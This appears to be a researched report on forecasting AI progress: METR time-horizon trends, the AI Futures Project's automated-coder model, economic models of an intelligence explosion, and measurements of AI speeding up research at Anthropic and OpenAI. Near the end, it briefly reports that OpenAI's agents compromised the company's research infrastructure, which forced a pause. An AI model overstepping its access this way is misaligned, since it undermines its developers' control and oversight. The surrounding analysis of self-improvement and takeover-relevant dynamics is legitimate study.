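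The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published in November, found that different ways of treating uncertainty in how long tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR has overestimated the length of all its tasks by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long, but the doubling time is unaffected. However, METR may have given harder tasks to more able people, which would affect the doubling time, and the analysis could not rule this out.

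METR published results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). They include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

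Forecasters can also estimate a model's horizon from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 37 benchmarks into one score, so it still works when a single test becomes too easy. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. In August the AI Futures Project estimated that the index was growing by 15 points a year. By that rule, the horizon would double every four months, which is close to METR's figure for the period since 2023.

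The conversion is rough. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's own version of the index to predict an 80% horizon of about six hours for Mythos Preview. Naam gives METR's measurement as four hours, so the prediction was about 50% too high.

### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project's model, which underlies several of the forecasts in the previous section, simulates progress in three stages. It first estimates when an automated coder will arrive, then when AI will match the best human researchers in research taste and become a superhuman AI researcher. In the last stage, AI improves itself without human researchers, first to top-expert level and then to superintelligence.

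In the December 2025 version, the first stage starts from METR's trend. The forecaster has to guess the time horizon an automated coder would need. Each tenfold increase in that horizon adds 3.3 doublings, or about 10 months at the pace since 2024 and 21 months at the pace since 2019. The model then slows the trend if chips, electricity or investment run short, and speeds it up as AI helps with the research. The authors also assume that each doubling will probably be easier than the one before.

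Research taste, the ability to choose good experiments, drives the second stage. An automated coder lets a company set up experiments much faster, but the company still has limited computing power to run them. The length of this stage depends on how much that shortage slows research, how good the AI's taste is when coding becomes automatic, and how fast that taste improves.

The computer runs the simulation many times, drawing each uncertain input from a range, and produces a spread of dates. Forecasters then adjust the result using their own judgement. In December 2025 Eli Lifland moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for errors in the model and possible shortages of data. He gave it a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of not arriving until after 2085.

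A model's design can affect the forecast date as much as its inputs do. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. The project attributed this more to changes in its modelling than to new evidence.

In August 2026 the project added two more anchors, or ways to estimate when an automated coder would arrive. It was unhappy with relying on time horizons because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. One new anchor is the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The other, which the authors prefer, is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Each author decides how to weight the three anchors.

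| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Current time horizon and its growth | Measured, reliably up to about 16 hours |
| Time horizon of an automated coder | Guess |
| Leading company's revenue and its past growth | Company figures and estimates |
| Revenue on reaching an automated coder | Guess |
| Current coding uplift | Surveys and small studies, which disagree widely |
| Coding uplift on reaching an automated coder | Guess, informed by the rest of the model |
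| AI's research taste and how fast it improves | Mostly judgement, with some early test results |

### The uplift calculation

The project also published a simplified version of the uplift method that needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the method follows the excess over 1 and assumes that it doubles at regular intervals. If u is the uplift today, U is the uplift at which AI counts as an automated coder, and d is the doubling time in months, the wait is

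d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. The excess, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2 doublings. At 5 months each, that is about 21 months, so the automated coder arrives around May 2028.

The other two rows below are illustrations, not anyone's forecast. They use the same threshold with more and less optimistic readings of the evidence.

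| Uplift today | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Wait from August 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 months | 2.7 | 9 months | May 2027 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo) | 5 months | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 7 months | 6.6 | 46 months | June 2030 |

Each of these starting points is defensible. An internal survey at Anthropic in April gave an average uplift of 4. An earlier METR study of programmers found between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The threshold matters much less. Using the full model's threshold of 32 instead of 20 would delay Kokotajlo's date by less than four months.

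The doubling time is also uncertain. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The amount above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. The project lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the model in the later survey, Mythos Preview, was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

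Anthropic's employees have since reported far larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) says that users of its best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. With an uplift of 12 and Kokotajlo's other two numbers, the wait falls to four months. Such a short wait is a reason to distrust the 12-fold estimate, since programmers are poor judges of their own speed. Todd cites METR research in which programmers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them, and considers an uplift of about 1.6 more realistic than the 4 in Anthropic's April survey.

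Experiments could eventually replace these surveys. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight. This method is sounder than asking people, but it compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how fast anyone would have worked without AI.

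By November Kokotajlo had dropped the 2028 date, and Mother Jones quotes him as expecting the intelligence explosion in 2027.

### Do the benchmarks represent real work?

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out, and METR acknowledges, that software scores all the tasks, none involves dealing with other agents, and mistakes have consequences in only a few. He also objects that METR's human completion times come from a small and unrepresentative group of people. The November reanalysis showed that these times affect the growth rate less than they affect the horizons. The artificiality of the tasks could affect both. In a separate study, METR found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass a standard benchmark's tests.

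Using figures from inside AI companies, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on the ECI are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to each task. Someone who already knows the project might finish up to ten times faster, which would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

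If the gap stays the same size, it delays the forecasts without overturning them. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or less than two years at METR's pace since 2023, and the AI Futures model already allows for some of it by requiring a long horizon. A growing gap would be more serious, and Naam argues that this one is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the estimated success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four- to eight-hour tasks. Since the agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, the length of task they could handle at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. METR's trend since 2023 would give about one and a half doublings in that time, so these figures don't settle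 whether the gap is growing.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in areas beyond programming, such as self-driving and general computer use, but very different time horizons. A forecast for automated coding can therefore be right but of little help in predicting when AI will match the best lawyers or managers.

### Is growth faster than exponential?

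The AI Futures Project reasons that AI will one day outperform people on tasks of any length, which would make its time horizon infinite. Doubling at a steady rate never reaches infinity, so the doublings must eventually get faster. Todd reports a related argument that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do so over several months.

A good objection from a reader replying to Todd is that a junior programmer who can finish a feature in a few weeks without help isn't necessarily ready to lead a project lasting years, which takes different skills.

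The data don't settle whether time horizons are growing faster than exponentially. METR compared several curves for models released up to March 2025, and steady exponential growth fitted much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Doublings have since become more frequent, but a single change to a faster exponential around 2024 would look much the same, and Epoch AI sees such a change in the ECI. The assumption that doublings will keep getting faster therefore rests mostly on argument, yet it can make a forecast based on time horizons years earlier. It matters less for the uplift method, which is one reason the authors prefer that method.

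### Do the three anchors confirm one another?

Kokotajlo got nearly the same date for an automated coder from time horizons, revenue and coding uplift. The agreement struck him and made him somewhat more confident. He says he guessed the inputs without first working out what dates they would give.

The agreement is still weak evidence. One person chose the thresholds for all three methods, and someone who already expects an automated coder in about two years will tend to find thresholds about two years away reasonable. The methods also share the same projections of computing power and algorithmic progress, so an error in those projections would shift all three dates together. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simplified uplift model before he chose his own inputs for uplift. Agreement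 would be stronger evidence if different people had set the inputs for each method without knowing one another's forecasts.

### What if companies slow down?

Since August 2026, the project has based all its dates on the assumption that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, it had not settled whether its forecasts allowed for government intervention or other deliberate delays. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI support and Jensen Huang and President Trump oppose. A slowdown would delay the milestones past the model's dates even if every input were correct.

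## How could AI that does AI research produce superintelligence within years?

The last stage of the AI Futures model, in which AI improves itself, depends on I. J. Good's argument that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Economists have since turned the argument into a growth model in which an explosion follows only under certain conditions. Researchers have little evidence on whether AI research meets those conditions.

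### The argument, premise by premise

The current version of the argument has six premises:

1. AI will be able to do AI research as well as the best human researchers, at a cost companies can afford.
2. A company with such an AI can run a huge number of copies on the computers it already has.
3. Those copies will find better algorithms and training methods, which the company can use almost at once.
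4. Each improvement will add enough research effort to outweigh the greater difficulty of finding the next one.
5. Research will not run short of anything else it needs, such as computing power for experiments.
6. An AI that becomes far better at AI research will also become far better than people at nearly everything else.

The number of copies is the easiest part to estimate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) starts from the roughly 10^13 tokens that OpenAI's computers can generate in a day. In one set of tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens while working on research tasks for up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by that figure gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and it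 assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

Most of this research is about an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, because companies can use better software immediately, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

When Good wrote "unquestionably", he assumed that a smarter machine will always find the next improvement at least as easily as the last. A blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, gives chess as a counterexample, because each increase in computing power improves play by less than the one before. If machine design works the same way, so that the rate of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, a self-improving machine's intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly.

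### The growth equation

Most of the economic models descend from one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a version that gives the growth rate directly. In its simplest form, for AI software, it is

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · R^λ

- A is software efficiency, the amount of useful work that AI does with a given amount of computation. Its growth rate is the proportion by which it rises in a year.
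- R is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers double the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, they raise it by only 41%, because they duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate, unless research effort increases.

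β is positive in most fields, so people have to keep adding researchers to maintain the pace. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Yet at one doubling every two years, density doubled about 20 times over those four decades or so, while the number of researchers doubled only about four times. Steady growth at those rates implies that λ is nearly five times β. No explosion followed, because a denser chip is not a chip researcher.

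With automated AI research, better software does add researchers. If A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for R, and absorbing the constants into θ, gives

growth rate of A = θ · A^(λ − β)

Growth therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and fades if λ is smaller. Researchers usually report the ratio λ/β, so the threshold is 1.

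Suppose the first doubling of A takes 12 months. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.5, or 1.41, so each takes 0.71 times as long as the one before. The total time stays below 12 / (1 − 0.707), or 41 months, however many doublings there are. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before.

| Doubling of A | λ = 1, β = 0.5 | λ = β | λ = 0.5, β = 1 |
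|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 34 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | 40 months | 10 years | 75 years |

### Where the mathematics breaks down

In the accelerating case, the equation produces infinitely many doublings before the end of month 41. The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects this to happen (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Forethought, 2026).

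One reason is that the equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI has to build its successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop in which computer speeds double in two years and the researchers are programs running on those computers. The next doubling then takes one year and the one after that six months, so speed would become infinite within four years. Ord shows that a loop made of separate steps can do this only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Companies could shorten that, or keep improving a model they have already trained, but some minimum delay would remain. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but it couldn't become infinite by a particular date.

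The equation also gives absurd results for very large research efforts. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Epoch AI, 2025), Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many brilliant researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Economists developed the equation for economies in which research effort grows by a few percent a year, but in an explosion it would grow many times faster. Software efficiency must also have some physical limit, so λ/β would eventually fall below 1.

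Ord thinks growth in a plausible intelligence explosion would accelerate while AI replaced human researchers and shortened the research loop, then continue at a fast but constant rate, and finally level off. If the constant rate were ten times today's, each year would bring a decade of progress at the current pace. Superintelligence could therefore arrive within a few years without endless acceleration, provided growth didn't level off too soon. But nobody knows how many doublings separate an AI that matches the best researchers from a superintelligence.

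### Is λ greater than β?

Researchers estimate the ratio λ/β by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort. If efficiency doubles three times while effort doubles twice, the ratio is 1.5. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, put the ratio between 1 and 4 and concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares that estimate with his own and others, including one by Davidson and Tom Houlden and one by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

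| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Growth of efficiency and effort in AI software | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
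| Tadepalli | Mainly the computation needed to run language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. The highest central value, 1.89, depends on how research effort is measured. Ho and Whitfill obtained it by counting published papers on language processing, which leaves out ideas from elsewhere, such as a design feature that language models took from computer vision. For the same kind of AI, they also tried measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. On a logarithmic scale, staff grew by 0.85 a year and computing power by 1.3. Giving computing power two thirds of the weight, effort grew by about 1.15 a year while efficiency grew by 1.1, so the ratio is about 0.96, just below the threshold.

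Other errors could go in either direction. The data come from years when companies were also greatly increasing their computing power, and some software improvements work well only at large scale, so the ratio could be lower once computing power stops growing. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise the ratio.

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress could accelerate if Ho and Whitfill's estimates are right. Averaged across three fields, those estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, and most of these models assume that λ can't exceed 1. If λ is 1 and the ratio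 of λ to β stays the same, progress still accelerates, because that depends only on the ratio. The tenfold speed-up then takes about 23 months, because the difference between λ and β is smaller.

Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, objects to counting all research effort in one unit, because that implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model separates efficiency, the amount of research AI does with a given amount of computation, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do. An explosion needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research, while improving capability alone forces a company to spread the same computing power over more tasks.

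Tadepalli estimates the return on capability at 3.45, well above the threshold, but the return on efficiency at only 1.07. When he varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, 49% of his simulations produced an explosion. He warns against reading this as a probability, since he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, but the result does show how close the central estimates are to the threshold. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, and uncertainty about its growth affected the results more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined. His model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments.

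### Can more thinking replace more experiments?

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power. With ten times as many researchers and the same computers, a company could choose its experiments more carefully and run smaller ones. At some point, though, the extra researchers might be waiting for computers to become available. How much they would help depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily labour can replace computing power. If σ is above 1, growing amounts of labour can make up for fixed computing power, but if it is below 1, the fixed computing power eventually limits progress.

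In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period, so how much computation the companies used per employee gives some indication of how easily labour and computation can replace each other. When Whitfill and Wu measured raw computation, they found a σ of 2.58, which means labour could easily replace computation. When they instead measured the number of experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, σ was about zero, which means labour could not replace experiments at all.

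With σ at 2.58, the condition for an explosion is still that λ exceeds β. With σ below 1, an explosion requires a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. They had only 27 data points, and they had to assume, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computation for research as for training. They warn that if this ratio changed much over the decade, the result for near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong.

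Ho and Whitfill consider the intermediate case, where σ equals 1. Computation then accounts for about two thirds of research effort, and AI can multiply only the remaining third. This cuts λ/β to a third of its value, so even the estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63, and all of their central estimates fall below 1.

A shortage of computing power could still leave room for a large speed-up. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the economists' objection using a formula in which σ, a measure of how easily labour can replace computing power, is about 0.83. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast as today. Progress could not accelerate forever, but decades of it could happen in a year. The result depends heavily on σ. If labour and computation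 start with equal weight and λ is 1, the maximum speed-up is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is about 30 when σ is 0.83 but only 2 when σ is 0.5. Existing estimates are far too imprecise to tell these values apart.

### The case that the loop is too weak

Naam expects AI to do its own research without help one day, but he doubts that an intelligence explosion would follow. In September 2026 he calculated that, on the best current data, the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. His main reason is that returns diminish at every step. Each gain in ability produces a smaller speed-up in research, and further gains take exponentially more computing power and money.

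In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he extends the argument to large teams of AI agents. Agents working in parallel solve many problems faster, but in the experiments he reviews, adding more of them soon stops helping with harder problems. This means λ in the growth equation is low. Millions of AI researchers might then add much less than one would expect from their number. However, his evidence concerns copies of current models, and each round of self-improvement would also make the individual researchers better.

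Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also find that the loop is currently too weak to sustain itself, but by a much smaller margin. They calculate that it would sustain itself if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Since the launch of coding agents, each point has raised it by about 9%. The index rises five points each time the time horizon doubles, so research productivity would have to double over the same period. It currently rises by a little over half.

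The 9% is a rough estimate based on how much AI reportedly speeds up engineers. Programmers have overestimated the speedup before, so the true shortfall could be closer to Naam's estimate. But Cunningham and colleagues find that the figure has been increasing. If the loop falls short by a factor of less than two and is getting stronger, it could become self-sustaining within a few years, but if it falls short by a factor of ten, it probably needs a breakthrough, as Naam believes.

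The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion from research spending. They find that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of progress has cost more than the last. Using an economic model of self-improvement, they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, since β is positive in both worked cases above and one of them accelerates. The rising cost is a more serious problem for an explosion driven by software alone, because computing power stops growing in that scenario.

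Defenders of the argument reply that these calculations leave out improvements in research taste. Counting AI researchers ignores the possibility that one outstanding researcher is worth more than a very large number of mediocre ones. If better software also makes each AI a better researcher, research effort could grow faster than A. In the case with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, progress would accelerate if each doubling of A raised effective research effort more than fourfold. Nobody has measured this effect. Ho and Whitfill add that it could instead make acceleration less likely, because intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than the efficiency these models track.

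Better research taste would also ease the shortage of computing power, because researchers who choose experiments well need fewer of them. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI systems sometimes predicted better than human experts which ideas would work. They suggest that AI might also learn more from small experiments, run experiments with less computing power, or find improvements that need no experiments. Researchers already use small models to predict how larger ones will perform. But if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, AI must keep getting better at learning from small experiments to prevent the shortage from returning, so a single advance of this kind isn't enough.

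Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that if software alone can't sustain an intelligence explosion, AI might still drive one by improving chip designs and then building chip factories. These feedback loops have longer delays, so they are weaker reasons to expect superintelligence within a few years.

### From AI research to everything else

Better AI research leads to superintelligence only if the gains spread to other kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making training algorithms more efficient, from the broad ones that matter in the wider economy. AI that does AI research could accelerate progress in the narrow capabilities without improving the broad ones much. The economist Robin Hanson similarly compares AI companies, in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, to a country that trains its people mainly in mathematics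 and hopes to get rich by selling mathematical advice. He suspects that human intelligence depends less on a few general tricks than on many particular skills, which an AI would have to learn one by one.

Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, thinks the term "intelligence explosion" is misleading. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, an interview with Patel, he compared it to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did simultaneous changes in farming, transport, law and finance.

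Dwarkesh Patel has since become much more confident that the gains would spread. He expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times as many training environments (simulated tasks on which models practise) as exist now. This should work well where software can check the answers. But in a field such as biology, AI may have to learn from slow and expensive experiments, and running more copies of the AI doesn't make cells grow faster. An explosion could therefore produce AI far better than any human at mathematics, programming and AI research years before it produced superintelligence across virtually all mental tasks.

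## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI almost certainly helps the leading companies develop new models faster, but nobody outside them knows by how much. Published estimates of the pace of progress with AI's help range from about 10% faster to three times as fast. The high estimates all come from Anthropic, whose internal records METR examined in autumn 2026.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

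A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They studied test scores for unreleased models, training computation, staffing and the use of AI agents, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), they did not try the unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

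The redactions are a bigger problem. METR disclosed at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic could remove anything non-public, and that it had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That is a serious reason, but outsiders still have to take much of METR's judgement on trust.

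### How much faster?

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. METR based its overall judgement partly on evidence it could not publish, and not everyone on its team agreed with the judgement.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
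| Same index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score, but not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption produces the range from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. According to Brinsa, METR considered most of the alternative assumptions about equally good fits to the data.

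METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Adding other developers' models may correct underestimated scores for Anthropic's older models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

One unusually large model could cause a single jump, but a lasting rise in the growth rate needs a lasting cause. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph and found that it fits a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. The newest unreleased models make it unlikely that the increase was only a jump.

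METR also says the estimate may be too high, because the index favours tasks with checkable answers and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It says the estimate may instead be too low, because some growth rates have recently risen further and the index has sometimes understated practical gains.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training computation is not the cause. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode on the findings, Rodriguez says hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. Anthropic staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher credited AI with letting people try many more ideas, including experiments they used to skip because writing the code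 could take up to two days. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, the simplest reading is that AI contributes 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and that without AI the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace. If Anthropic is really moving at 1.3 times its old pace, AI contributes 0.24 of the extra 0.3. So even if the 80% is right, AI's contribution is uncertain because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

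The best rival explanation is that Anthropic caught up with an advance OpenAI had already made. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that the industry's best scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused the change. Anthropic had no such speed-up in 2024 but had one of about the same size in late 2025, so the same kind of training may have improved its models later.

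METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic similarly attributed the upward bend in its own index to advances by human researchers in the spring, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the company's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview. The acceleration has lasted, but that is weaker evidence for AI's role than it seems, because OpenAI's faster pace after 2024 also lasted.

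The rival explanation also has a weakness. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so nostalgebraist has to assume that the large gains from this training came more than half a year later. The public evidence isn't enough to decide between the two explanations, though METR's redacted evidence may well be.

### Why is OpenAI's figure so much smaller?

OpenAI published its own measurements on 18 November. On its internal version of the Epoch index, its leading models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the industry has improved by 14 points a year since late 2024. The Russian technology site iXBT reports both rates in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's rate is 17% higher than the industry estimate, compared with a 90% rise for Anthropic.

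Much of the gap could come from where each comparison starts. OpenAI's begins after reasoning models had raised the industry's pace, while METR compares Anthropic with a period when it had not yet fully benefited from them. If nostalgebraist is right, each company's pace has doubled once, but only Anthropic's doubling falls within the period measured.

Anthropic may still be progressing faster than OpenAI at present. On dprkay's reading of METR's graph, Anthropic is gaining about 29 points a year, which would be nearly twice OpenAI's rate if a point meant the same on both companies' indexes. Nobody has published the information needed to check whether it does. Naam also notes that Anthropic has not released records of agents' everyday work as detailed as OpenAI's.

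OpenAI also interrupted its own research after its agents compromised the company's research infrastructure in July. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, then restricted work on its Astra models. But OpenAI found that other models used about 85% of the computing power that Astra lost under the restrictions. The two-week pause covered only about 3% of the period over which OpenAI measured its progress, so it explains little of the gap.

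OpenAI's index rose only slightly, while its use of agents grew much faster. In October, agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays for each researcher every calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Some of the benefit may not have appeared yet, because a model's score reflects research done months earlier. OpenAI warned in September that overall progress would probably not grow as fast as such measures.

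Its headline result is that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. This needs similar care because researchers choose what to delegate, and OpenAI acknowledges that changes in their choices may explain part of the improvement. Success also depends heavily on the type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run, 35% of requests to launch one, and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

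### Can people judge how much AI helps them?

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than either index shows. In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express, staff had reported half that figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. An earlier Anthropic survey had found a gain of only 50%.

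Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the October polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's productivity is not the same as a company's speed. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

METR has good reason to distrust such answers. In an experiment from February to June 2025, it randomly chose the tasks on which experienced open-source developers could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and experts predicted a cut of 38 to 39%, but the developers took 19% longer with AI, according to METR's summary on the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown's website.

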